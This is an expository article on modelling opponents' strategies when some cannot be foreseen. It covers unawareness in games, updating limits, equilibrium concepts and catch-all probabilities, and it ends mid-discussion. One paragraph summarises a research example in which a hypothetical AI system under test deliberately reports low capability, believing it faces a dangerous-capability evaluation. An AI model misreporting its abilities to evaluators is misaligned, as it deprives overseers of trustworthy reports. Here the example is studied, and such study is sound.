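# Modelling other agents' strategies when not all of them can be foreseen

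## The problem of predicting strategies one has not thought of

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what other parties choose, as when firms set prices or two people negotiate a contract. To choose well, each party has to predict what the others will do, usually by listing their possible actions and assigning a probability to each. But the others may have options that the predicting party never thought of, and a calculation based on an incomplete list can be badly wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Work on this problem is spread across game theory, probability theory and philosophy, and much of it starts from a few shared terms.

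### Basic terms

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each combination of strategies is for each player. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player does in every situation that may come up in the game. The table shows a standard example, the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs used in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017). Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter who picks the row.

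| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A hunter who does not know what the other will do can still hold a belief over strategies, which assigns a subjective probability to each thing the other may do. If the hunter gives probability *p* to the other's hunting stag, then hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and hunting hare has 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one half. The strategy with the highest expected payoff, given a belief, is a best response to that belief. A player can also choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin between stag and hare. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, while a pure strategy involves no randomising.

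Sometimes a player hardly needs a belief about the other players. One strategy weakly dominates another if its payoff is never lower, whatever the others do, and is higher in at least one case. Neither strategy in the table weakly dominates the other. But if a lone stag hunter got 1 instead of 0, stag would weakly dominate hare, and no belief about the other hunter could make hare the better choice.

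A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The Stag Hunt has one where both hunt stag, one where both hunt hare, and one where each tosses a fair coin to decide. The definition does not explain why a player should expect the others to play their part in an equilibrium. Aumann (1987) pointed out in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that player 1 has reason to play the equilibrium strategy only if player 2 will, and player 2 only if player 1 will. He called this argument "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

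### Where the probabilities come from

In the early decades of the field, theorists treated two kinds of problem separately. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, recall that a decision maker was supposed to use subjective probabilities against a neutral "nature", such as the weather, and equilibrium or a worst-case rule against an interested adversary. As early as 1957, Luce and Raiffa suggested that a player might also assign probabilities to an adversary's strategies, based on the structure of the game and any available psychological information.

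Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treat a player in a game as facing an ordinary decision under uncertainty. The player forms a probability distribution over what the others will do, then picks a best response to it. Their central point, as Levi explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, is that no norm of Bayesian rationality determines how a player should arrive at those probabilities. Whether the others are rational is an empirical question, as are their goals and beliefs, and the player should use all the evidence about how they have behaved. Rational players who follow this advice may well end up outside any Nash equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey look to cognitive psychology for help with the probabilities. They also think that the difference between single and repeated games matters more on their approach than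 in conventional theory, which makes sense if the probabilities are to rest on observed behaviour.

Harsanyi (1982), in a comment also titled *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this discards information. The players are rational and expect each other to be rational, and the equilibrium concepts of game theory are attempts to work out what follows from that. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they expect each other to be less than fully rational. Aumann later agreed with him, arguing that Kadane and Larkey had ignored the fact that a rational player must consider how the others reason about him.

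How much a theorist can predict from the information depends on what else they assume. *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* (Nau, 2011) lists the usual assumptions: payoffs are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), rationality is common knowledge and leads to an equilibrium, and any remaining uncertainty comes from a common prior, a single probability distribution from which all the players started. Aumann proved that with common knowledge of rationality and a common prior, play must form a correlated equilibrium, a relative of Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on linked random signals. But he acknowledged that the common prior does not follow from the Bayesian approach, and without it the conclusion is very weak. He constructed a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and beliefs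 under which two rational players both expect to win 3.

The Stag Hunt raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Each hunter can be certain that the other is rational and still not know whether to expect stag or hare, since each choice is the best reply to itself. Harsanyi was right that players should use mutual rationality as evidence, but in many games it narrows a player's belief without determining it, so Kadane and Larkey's question of where the rest comes from remains open. Bacharach and Hurley, whom Larrouy and Lecouteux quote, called the players' priors "the central unknowns of the theory". Larrouy and Lecouteux complain that theorists often pick an equilibrium first and then construct the prior from it, which does not help a player who has yet to decide.

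One proposal comes from the game theorist Ken Binmore. The player imagines each piece of news that might arrive and notes what he would believe on hearing it. These gut reactions will usually contradict each other, so he "massages" them until they are consistent, then works out the prior that would have produced them. This describes careful reflection fairly well, but the player still needs a list, in this case of the news that might arrive.

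The same holds for more formal treatments, and here the two camps of 1982 do not differ. The probability a player assigns to an opponent's move is usually defined as the number *p* at which the player would be equally happy with a dollar if the opponent makes the move or a dollar with an objective chance of *p*. Aumann and Dreze noticed that in a game such bets can change the probability they are supposed to measure. In their example, two players get 7 each if they coordinate on one pair of strategies, 1 each if they coordinate on another, and nothing if they miss. If each player also has a side bet that pays 8 when the other picks the low-paying strategy, the low pair is worth 9 each and the high pair still 7 each, while in a mismatch the player who chose the high-paying strategy gets 8 and the other gets nothing. This is another Stag Hunt, and 7 each is no longer the obvious outcome. Aumann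 and Dreze avoid the difficulty by using only preferences among lotteries over the game's outcomes and the strategies a player actually has. Their theorem then yields a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies, but the theorist supplies the set of those strategies at the start. Likewise, in Aumann's 1987 model each possible state of the world already specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including every player's action, so a player in the model could not come to suspect a strategy missing from the description.

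### A contract with a missing column

A small example shows how failing to think of a strategy can hurt an agent. Agent A has received a draft contract from agent B. A can sign it as drafted (Sign) or pay for safeguards first (Guard). A has thought of two strategies that B might be following. In Fair, B keeps to the spirit of the deal. In Tough, B keeps to the deal but bargains hard over every ambiguity. A gives Fair a probability of 0.6 and Tough 0.4. B also has a third strategy, Loophole, which A has not thought of. In Loophole, B uses a clause in the draft to take the payment and deliver almost nothing. The table gives A's payoffs.

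| | Fair (0.6) | Tough (0.4) | Loophole (not conceived by A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| **Guard** | 5 | 5 | 3 |

On the two columns A can see, Sign has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, against 5 for Guard. Sign is the best response for any probability of Fair above one sixth, so A could be quite wrong about the balance between Fair and Tough and still choose correctly. The choice is much more sensitive to the third column, Loophole. If A knew of Loophole and gave it a probability of only about 0.10, with the rest split between Fair and Tough in the same proportions as before, Sign and Guard would have equal expected payoffs. Any higher probability would make Guard the better choice.

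A is uncertain between Fair and Tough, but it is what economists and logicians call unaware of Loophole. According to Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, an agent uncertain about an event can conceive of it but does not know whether it obtains, whereas an event of which the agent is unaware is not present to its mind at all. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and illustrates it with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has in mind a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, and the buyer has in mind a possible innovation that would add $20. Each is uncertain about one event and unaware of the other's, so the owner weighs $100 against $80 while the buyer weighs $100 against $120.

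Being unaware of an event is different from giving it probability zero. Holliday distinguishes the two with a symmetry condition, under which an agent is aware of an event exactly when it is aware of the event's not happening. An agent that gives Loophole probability zero has considered it and is certain that B will not do it. A has no such certainty, because it has no opinion about Loophole. Both agents would sign the contract today. But if a friend asked, "Have you checked what happens under clause 14?", the question might change how A sees the whole contract, while it would tell the other agent nothing new, because that agent has already ruled Loophole out. Coming to conceive of a possibility one had missed is called awareness growth.

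An agent can be unaware of some possibilities and still reason well about the others. Schipper notes that economists usually assume an agent makes no mistakes in reasoning about the events it can conceive of, and A fits that description, but its confidence is misplaced. Holliday gives the case of an investor who is sure that a firm is profitable when it is in fact losing money and hiding this by fraud. The investor understands what profitability is. He may be overconfident because he has never conceived of a certain sophisticated kind of fraud, and so has not noticed that none of his checks ruled it out. A is overconfident in its figure of 7.6 for the same sort of reason.

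### Breadth and depth

An agent's foresight can fall short in breadth, when others have strategies it has not thought of, or in depth, when it knows the available moves but does not follow their consequences far enough. A chess player knows every legal move, and the rules fix every possible strategy of the opponent, but the player can still lose by not looking enough moves ahead to see the damage. A's problem with Loophole is one of breadth. It would be one of depth if A had read the clause and knew that B could invoke it, but had stopped working through the consequences after the first year of the contract.

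The difference matters because the remedies differ. More computing time helps the chess player, but it may not help A, who could spend it all recalculating the two visible columns. Putting oneself in the other's place may not help either. Larrouy and Lecouteux argue that people form beliefs about other players by simulation, running their own decision process on the goals and beliefs they attribute to the other. They note that this fails when the attributed goals or beliefs are wrong, or when the other reasons differently. It should also fail when the other has the wider repertoire, since A would consider only the options for B that A can think of. The distinction between breadth and depth is less clear in long games, where a strategy is a plan for every contingency. An agent that looks only three steps ahead has in effect failed to conceive of the part of its opponent's plan that covers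 the fourth.

### Why updating does not fill the gap

One might hope that experience would correct A. The standard way to learn from evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

Suppose that, early in the negotiations, B gives way at once on the price. A thinks B would do this with probability 0.3 if playing Fair and 0.1 if playing Tough. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.82 for Fair and 0.18 for Tough. This raises the expected payoff of Sign from 7.6 to 8.9. Now suppose that B would give way with probability 0.9 if playing Loophole, since a party that does not mean to deliver loses little by being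 generous. The concession was therefore a warning, but A read it as good news because A had not considered Loophole, the hypothesis that best explained it, and so raised the probability of Fair instead.

Another agent gives Loophole a probability of 0.1 from the start, Fair 0.54 and Tough 0.36. Before the concession it is nearly indifferent, with expected values of 4.84 for Sign and 4.80 for Guard. Afterwards its probability for Loophole is 0.31, and it clearly prefers Guard, at 4.4, to Sign, at about −0.1. The same evidence and the same rule moved the previous agent in the opposite direction.

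More evidence of this kind would not help A, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses on A's list. After every update their probabilities again add up to one, which leaves none for any other hypothesis. (The agent that was certain B would not play Loophole cannot correct itself by updating either, since zero times any number is zero, but it could repair the mistake by changing a number.) If B did something that was impossible under both Fair and Tough, the sum in the rule would be zero, and dividing by it would be undefined. A would then know that its list was wrong but have no rule for extending it. A might also doubt its list earlier, on seeing something that was very improbable under every hypothesis it had thought of. That is a sensible habit, but it is an addition to Bayes' rule, and it would not have helped here because A gave the concession a probability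 of 0.22, which is too high to raise doubt.

The next sections cover formal models of games in which some players are unaware of some moves, and then the catch-all, a single hypothesis to which an agent assigns probability for everything it has not thought of. Later sections describe ways to improve the prediction using an opponent's goals, the limits of its look-ahead, a list of candidate strategies and observations of its play. The last two problems are how to choose without a complete probability distribution, and whether to commit to a plan before thinking of all the possibilities.

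## Games in which players are unaware of some moves

The contract table showed two versions of the same game, A's with two columns and the full one with three. Standard game theory allows only one version because it assumes that every player knows the same game. In the 1960s, Harsanyi showed how to relax this assumption when players lack information, for instance about each other's payoffs, but his method still requires every player to be aware of every possible move. From about 2004, several theorists built models that drop this requirement and let each player reason with a version of the game that may be incomplete.

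### A tree for each picture

In a game tree, each branching point is a position where a player has to choose, each branch is a move, and the payoffs are at the ends. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a very small tree, whose two players we can call Carol and Dan. Carol moves first. If she goes down, the game ends, and if she goes across, Dan chooses a move.

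| Carol's move | Dan's move | Carol gets | Dan gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | none | 1 | 1 |
| Across | Across | 0 | 2 |
| Across | Down | 2 | 3 |

Dan prefers 3 to 2, so he would go down. Carol expects this, so she does better by going across. "Carol across, Dan down" is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose Carol has never thought of Dan's going down. She then believes that going across would give her 0, so she goes down and takes 1. Carol reasons correctly, but the equilibrium predicts the wrong move because it treats her strategy as a best response to a move she is unaware of.

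Halpern and Rêgo model such a game as a collection of trees. One is the modeller's tree, which shows what can really happen, and the others show the game as some player might see it. A rule assigns two things to each position where a player moves, in every tree: the tree which that player takes to be the real game, and the positions in that tree where the player might be. Because the rule also applies inside the players' own trees, it determines how Carol thinks Dan sees the game, how she thinks he thinks she sees it, and so on. Several conditions keep the collection consistent. For example, players do not forget moves they were once aware of, and nobody in the game as a player sees it is aware of more than that player is.

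Suppose Carol and Dan are both aware of every move, but Carol thinks there is a probability *p* that Dan has not noticed he can go down. Modelling this takes three trees. The modeller's tree is the game in the table. Carol's tree starts with a chance move that makes Dan unaware with probability *p* and aware otherwise. The third tree is the small one, without Dan's down move, and the rule assigns it to Dan wherever he is unaware. An ordinary probability can thus represent one player's uncertainty about another's awareness, provided the uncertain player can name the move.

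Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed another version, which *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) also uses. It has a forest of trees ordered by richness. A player's information set, the set of positions that the player cannot tell apart, may lie in a poorer tree than the player's actual position, whereas in a standard game both lie in the same tree. The information set therefore represents both what the player knows and what the player can conceive of.

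### Equilibrium when the pictures differ

A generalized Nash equilibrium, as Halpern and Rêgo define it, contains a strategy for every pair of a player and a picture that the player might take to be the real game. Each of these strategies must be a best response, within its picture, to the strategies that the others use there. Carol with the small picture counts as a different agent from Carol with the large one. She could hardly have planned for a discovery she did not foresee, and once she has made it she cannot go back and change her earlier moves. (The same fact makes trouble for commitments, a later subject.)

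The example has four such pairs. In the small tree, Dan can only go across, so a Carol who believes that tree is the whole game goes down. A fully aware Dan goes down if he gets to move. The actual Carol is aware of every move but unsure whether Dan is. Going across gives her 0 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an expected payoff of 2(1 − *p*), while going down gives her 1. She therefore goes across if *p* is below one half.

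| Player | Picture the player takes to be real | Move if *p* < ½ | Move if *p* > ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | All moves, with doubt about Dan | Across | Down |
| Carol | Small tree | Down | Down |
| Dan | All moves | Down | Down |
| Dan | Small tree | Across | Across |

When *p* is above one half, Carol and Dan get 1 each instead of 2 and 3, even though both know the whole game. The rule now also gives the correct result in the original case, where Carol herself is unaware of Dan's move, because it assigns her the small tree and she goes down.

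Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this sort has a generalized Nash equilibrium. They build a large standard game with a separate player for each combination of an original player and a picture of the game. A chance move at the start selects one of the trees, and each new player receives its payoffs only if the selected tree is the one in its picture. The Nash equilibria of the large game correspond one to one to the generalized equilibria of the original. Known results about standard games guarantee that the large game has a Nash equilibrium, so the original game has a generalized one.

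The example has another equilibrium, for any *p*, in which Carol goes down and the aware Dan would have gone across. Dan loses nothing by this plan because he never gets to move, but it is hard to believe he would carry it out. The usual defence of such equilibria is that a player could write a computer program to play the game and then leave. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that this defence fails under unawareness, since a player who learns of new moves has to rewrite the program. They therefore generalize sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that rules out Dan's empty threat because it requires a best response at every position, including those that play never reaches.

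The order of solution matters for prediction. The small tree could be solved without knowing *p* or what an aware Dan would do, but Carol with the full picture had to solve it first to know how an unaware Dan would behave. The dependence runs one way because players can ascribe to others only pictures no richer than their own. In the contract example, B can reproduce A's calculation, see that 7.6 beats 5, and count on A to sign. A will choose exactly as it would against a party that had only Fair and Tough to choose from. These models are therefore useful to an agent predicting others less aware than itself, and to an outside analyst who sees everything. They are much less useful to an agent in A's position, at least until it suspects that something is missing.

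### Mistakes about another player's picture

A player who is aware of more moves may not do better, because she can know every move and still be wrong about what the other player knows. In *Games with Unawareness*, Feinberg (2020) represents a situation as a collection of ordinary games: the game as Alice sees it, the game as Alice thinks Bob sees it, and so on for every chain of viewpoints. In his first example, both players know all the moves in the table below. Alice picks the column, Bob picks the row, and Alice's payoff is listed first. Alice wrongly believes Bob is unaware of her move *a*3, and Bob knows she believes this.

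| | *a*1 | *a*2 | *a*3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***b*1** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| ***b*2** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| ***b*3** | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium of the full game is *a*2 with *b*1, which gives each player 2. But Alice thinks that Bob sees only the first two columns. In that smaller game, *a*1 with *b*2 is an equilibrium that gives each player 3. So she expects Bob to play *b*2 and plays *a*3, which she thinks he doesn't know about, hoping for 4. Bob foresees this and plays *b*3. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1, less than either would get in any equilibrium of either game.

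The damage depends on which equilibrium Alice expects. The smaller game has another equilibrium, *a*2 with *b*1. If she had expected Bob to play *b*1, her best reply would have been *a*2, and both would have received 2. So the problem of choosing among equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt, remains in the game as each player sees it.

In Feinberg's second example, a similar mistake helps the players. Two players meet ten times in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3. Both players know that they can defect, but each thinks the other has not thought of it and will realise it after the first defection. Defecting early would spoil the remaining rounds, so both cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, each expecting a total of 21. They actually get 18, still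 far more than the 0 each would get under standard reasoning if both knew what the other knew.

Telling someone about a possibility can also be a strategic move. In Feinberg's third example, a coffee-shop owner notices roadworks that may hold up a bakery delivery. If he says nothing, the baker sets out as usual, and since the delivery has an even chance of getting through, his expected payoff is 0. If he tells her, she can invoke the contract's clause on unforeseen events and deliver a day late at full price, which leaves him with −2, so he keeps quiet. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, design procurement rules to counter this kind of silence by paying a participant who is the only one to bring up something the others had missed. They also note that such a remark can matter even if it conveys no information in the usual sense. "We may or may not find an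 unexploded bomb near the railway station" is true whatever happens, but a buyer who had never thought of bombs would want to redraft the contract after hearing it.

In these examples, an agent's picture of the game is wrong because it leaves something out. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) allows pictures that are simply false. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, represents a game as a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what depends on what and what each agent observes. The paper extends this to a model containing a set of MAIDs, each paired with every agent's probabilities over the whole set. One pair describes reality. Because the probabilities in a pair are about other pairs, which contain probabilities of their own, the model can represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth.

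Their running example is a hypothetical test of an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The human tester sees the true capability and wants to know whether the system reports it honestly. The tester gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying, while the system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The system, however, thinks that the test is for dangerous capabilities, that the tester sees only its report, and that both of them understand the situation this way. It therefore always reports low capability. When its capability is high, the tester knows the report is false and does not deploy the system. The system's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas honest reporting would have given it 1. These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium in either the tester's diagram or the system's.

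Nash equilibria also exist in this model, but Foxabbott and colleagues think they are often unrealistic when agents start from incompatible beliefs, because they can conflict with the assumption that everyone knows that everyone is rational. They instead cut off the chain of beliefs about beliefs at some finite depth and work out best responses from the bottom up, much as in Carol's case. An agent that used the model to predict others would still have to start with a list of the diagrams they might believe in.

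### Probabilities over partial strategies

A player who is unaware of some moves cannot form a complete plan for itself or imagine one for another player. Foo and Schipper therefore treat a strategy as a list of answers to questions such as "what would this player do if these were the positions it considered possible?" The list covers every tree in the forest. A player who sees the game as the tree *T* can conceive only of the answers for *T* and for the trees with fewer moves that it ascribes to others. This part of the list is a *T*-partial strategy, and the player's beliefs are probabilities over the other players' partial strategies.

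A's probabilities, 0.6 for Fair and 0.4 for Tough, add up to one over the partial strategies in A's picture. They therefore describe only what B would do if Fair and Tough were all that B could think of. A might be exactly right about that and still have no belief about the B that has spotted the loophole. Foo and Schipper say that a combination of strategies "reaches" a position if it leads there within a given picture, and that a position "occurs" if actual play in the richest tree leads to it. A player can correctly work out which positions its opponents' partial strategies reach, even though a different position occurs.

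A player can still simplify its probabilities within the game as it sees it. It can describe an unpredictable opponent in two ways. A mixed strategy gives a probability to each complete plan, as if the opponent drew one at the start. A behaviour strategy gives separate probabilities to the moves at each decision point. Kuhn proved in 1953 that in standard games any mixed strategy can be replaced by a behaviour strategy that leads to every position with the same probability, provided that the player has perfect recall, meaning that it remembers what it knew and did earlier. The probability of a move at a decision point is the total probability of the plans that allow the point to be reached and choose that move, divided by the total probability of all plans that allow the point to be reached. Suppose an opponent has probability 0.5 of following "left, then up", 0.3 of "left, then down" and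 0.2 of going right. The behaviour strategy gives left a probability of 0.8 and then up a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and multiplying the two gives back 0.5. With ten decision points and two moves at each, this replaces probabilities for 1,024 plans with ten numbers.

Foo and Schipper show that the replacement still works under unawareness, for both whole and partial strategies. Perfect recall must now also require that players never lose awareness of a move. They also need a condition they call nondelusion, which allows players to miss features of what has happened but requires the positions they consider possible to include a counterpart of their actual one. Without this condition, the replacement can fail. Suppose a player expects to choose between *a* and *b* and then, only after *b*, between *a*′ and *b*′. An opponent's unforeseen move takes him directly to the later choice. He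 can explain being there only by supposing that he chose *b* earlier, which he did not. Suppose also that his mixed strategy is a coin toss between the plans "*a* and *a*′" and "*b* and *b*′". As he sees the game, the later choice always comes after *b*, so an equivalent behaviour strategy must give *b*′ probability one. But after the unforeseen move, the coin toss produces *a*′ half the time.

In standard games where every decision offers at least two moves, the converse of Kuhn's theorem also holds: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy, the players must have perfect recall. Under unawareness, Foo and Schipper can recover this converse only by requiring each player's awareness to stay constant along every path of play. The converse can fail even when awareness only grows. In one of their examples, a player could forget which of two moves she had made, but she is unaware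 of both when she has to choose, so she never makes either and the forgetting never affects her play. The condition is severe because it excludes any discovery during a game, but an agent forming beliefs about an opponent needs only the original direction of the theorem.

### Discovery through play

Theorists often justify equilibrium by saying that people who play a game many times learn what to expect from each other and settle into behaviour that nobody has reason to change. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, argues that this justification does not hold while players are still finding out which moves exist. He distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which a player becomes aware of new ones.

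In his first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an employee. She knows of two things he might do with it, and she prefers either outcome to doing the job herself. He also has a third option, which she is unaware of and which is better for him than the other two. She delegates, he takes the third option, and the payoffs are 0 for her and 10 for him. The equilibrium concepts proposed for games with unawareness all select this outcome, since each player responds optimally given his or her own view of the game. But the outcome cannot persist if the game is repeated, because the manager has now seen the third option and will do the job herself next time.

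Schipper models repeated play as a process that moves from one game with unawareness to another. After each round, the players face a "discovered version" of the game, which has the same physical moves and payoffs but updates each player's view of the game to include whatever they have just seen. Players never become less aware, and a finite tree allows only finitely many versions, so the process must eventually settle on one version, which Schipper calls a self-confirming game. It makes sense to look in that game for a self-confirming equilibrium, in which nobody discovers anything new, each player acts optimally given his or her beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Beliefs about what would have happened after other moves can still be wrong. Schipper proves that players who reason carefully about each other's rationality in every round can reach such an equilibrium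 from any finite game with unawareness.

Play can settle into a stable pattern before every player is fully aware of the game. In a second example, the manager has a move that the employee does not know about, which she can make only after he chooses a particular option. Her move would lead to the best outcome for both. But as he understands the game, that option is always worse than another, so he never chooses it and never learns of her move. She would like to tell him, but the rules of this game give her no way to do so. An agent that has not been surprised for a long time may therefore still be unaware of some moves, because it has avoided the situations that would reveal them.

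Some of Schipper's assumptions make discovery easier than in real life. Players who see a new outcome also learn immediately what it is worth to them. Röntgen, by contrast, whom Schipper mentions, discovered X-rays without realising the harm they could do. Other assumptions make discovery harder, since players care only about the current round and so have no reason to experiment to benefit later ones. A has only one contract to sign, so A would discover Loophole only after the damage was done.

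### A placeholder for the unknown move

The unaware players described so far do not suspect that they are missing anything, but people often do. A general may believe that the enemy has some new weapon without being able to imagine what it is, and may become more willing to negotiate as a result. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a virtual move, a branch in the player's own tree that stands for "something I have not thought of". The player describes what would follow as well as it can, even if it can only assign payoffs. They compare this to a chess program, which follows the moves to a certain depth and then scores the position. If the suspicion is mistaken, the virtual move corresponds to nothing in the modeller's tree. A player that expects to think of further options later can also include virtual moves for itself, and this may be a reason to delay a decision.

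A placeholder can change behaviour considerably. Schipper discusses a game in which two players always receive the same payoff. One of them can either end the game at once for 4 each, or continue and make a move that he believes guarantees 3. He has no reason to continue, so he never finds out that his partner has a further option at that point. If his model of the game includes placeholders there with sufficiently high payoffs, continuing becomes his only reasonable choice, and he discovers the option.

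That result depends on the payoffs attached to the placeholders, which the theory does not derive. Schipper states that he takes them as given, as is usual in game theory. The theory also does not determine how likely B is to make an unknown move. If A adds a virtual move for B and supposes that B would profit from it, B makes the move for certain in equilibrium, and if A supposes that B would lose by it, B never does. To express a probability in between, A can add a chance move that determines whether B has the unknown option, but A must then choose the probability that B has it.

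Whether A prefers Guard can depend on the payoffs it guesses for moves it has not foreseen. Suppose A adds a column for "something else" to its table. If A guesses the payoffs that Loophole really has, it prefers Guard when the column's probability is above about 0.10, as worked out earlier. If A guesses 0 instead of −20 for signing, that threshold rises to about 0.46. Either figure is hard to defend, because A is guessing at the consequences of something it cannot describe. A must also decide how much probability to give the column, which is the problem that theories of the catch-all address.

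## Reserving probability for strategies not yet conceived

An agent that adds a column for "something else" to its payoff table has to justify the column, give it a probability and guess its payoffs. In the standard logic of belief, an agent cannot believe that something is missing from its table, although the surprises everyone has had seem to justify that belief.

### Believing that something is missing

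In models of games with unawareness, a player believes a statement if it is true in every course of play that the player considers possible. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, apply this definition to the statement "there is a proposition of which I am unaware". The player can only consider propositions that it can express in terms of its own picture of the game, and it is aware of all of those. It therefore finds no example of such a proposition in any course of play it considers possible, so it believes that it is unaware of nothing. On this account, A is sure that its list is complete even though Loophole is missing from it.

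The result depends on how the logic represents unawareness. Grant and Quiggin represent it by leaving courses of play out of the player's model of the game. In Fagin and Halpern's 1988 approach, a player can implicitly know something without thinking of it explicitly, and such a player can know that it is unaware of something.

Grant and Quiggin keep their representation but let the player reason by induction as well as deduction. A player that has discovered new moves in the past knows that it used to be unaware of something, which gives it some reason to think that it still is. A player that sees that another player has overlooked something also has some reason to suspect that it has overlooked something itself. In both cases the player has inductive support for the claim that it is unaware of something and can act on that support, although this falls short of belief in the strict logical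 sense.

The argument from the player's own history is the better of the two, although its formal version seems to have a gap. The definition of support requires that the player does not believe the statement was ever false. But the player believes its current picture is complete, and that picture has not changed since its latest discovery, so it should believe that it has been fully aware since then, and so that the statement was false during that time. Grant and Quiggin mention this exception in passing. It seems harmless in practice, because a few months without surprises do not outweigh years of them. The alternative is also unattractive, because in the basic model of *Unintended Consequences* (2026) an agent may have to abandon its beliefs after repeated surprises, yet each time it acts with certainty that its new set of hypotheses contains the truth.

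The argument from other players is weaker. In a two-player game it rests on a sample of one, and Grant and Quiggin concede that one player may simply be better at the problem than the other. Chess masters who watch a beginner overlook a fork, for example, learn little about the gaps in their own knowledge.

Induction can also support the opposite conclusion, that a player's picture of the game is complete. Grant and Quiggin think a player may reasonably conclude this if it has always noticed the relevant possibilities at least five moves before they arose and the present game will end within five moves. A could use the same reasoning for a one-page contract of a familiar type, but hardly for a long draft that B's lawyers wrote.

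They also suggest that a trader should refuse a deal if induction supports the view that the other party knows of something that would turn it into a loss. In the sale of the firm described earlier, where the owner had thought of a lawsuit and the buyer of an innovation, either party could use this rule to avoid a sale that creates no value. Grant and Quiggin argue that the rule prevents all trade between people who are aware of different things only where there is nothing to gain from trading. A's contract does offer a gain, so A needs to know how likely an unforeseen strategy is, and the inductive argument does not provide that probability.

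### How much probability would change the choice

If A knew which strategies were missing, it could give each of them a little probability. Since it does not, suppose it gives a probability *ε* to the catch-all, which covers all of them together, and divides the rest between Fair and Tough in the old proportions. If A guesses the payoffs that Loophole really has, the expected payoffs are:

- Sign: 7.6(1 − *ε*) − 20*ε* = 7.6 − 27.6*ε*
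- Guard: 5(1 − *ε*) + 3*ε* = 5 − 2*ε*

Sign and Guard break even when *ε* is 2.6/25.6, the value of about 0.10 given earlier. The numerator, 2.6, is Sign's advantage over Guard if B's strategy is on the list. The denominator adds 23 to this, which is Guard's advantage over Sign if it is not on the list. The same formula works for any guess about the payoffs. The table keeps Guard's payoff at 3 and varies only what A gets from signing when B does something unforeseen.

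| Payoff from signing if B does something unforeseen | Probability above which Guard is better |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.25 |
| −20 | 0.10 |
| −100 | 0.025 |

An agent that assigns the catch-all a probability of 0.15 should guard if it expects to lose 20 and sign if it expects to lose 5. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) derive both numbers from an agent's choices: a belief about how likely it is to discover unknown consequences, and a utility for those consequences, which may not exist. The derivation shows which belief and utility an agent's choices commit it to, but not which utility A should adopt. A can at least look for limits on its loss. For example, if it pays B in instalments, it can lose no more than one instalment before it notices that something is wrong.

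### Counting the strategies seen once

A can estimate *ε* from its record. Suppose it has dealt with 50 parties like B. Of these, 28 played Fair, 19 played Tough, and three each used a different trick that A had not thought of. Standard clauses in the new draft block those three tricks, so A leaves them out of its table. A still has to estimate how likely the next party is to do something that A has never seen.

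Statisticians usually start from a judgement of symmetry called exchangeability. A treats the encounters as exchangeable if it gives the same results the same probability in any order, so that "Fair, Fair, Tough" is as probable as "Tough, Fair, Fair". Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence reasons as if each result were drawn independently from one fixed distribution whose proportions it does not know. It can then learn the proportions from experience. Under Laplace's rule, for instance, a result that has occurred *m* times in *n* trials has a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*n* + *t*) of occurring next, where *t* is the number of possible results. But A does not know *t*, and it cannot judge whether order matters for results that it cannot name.

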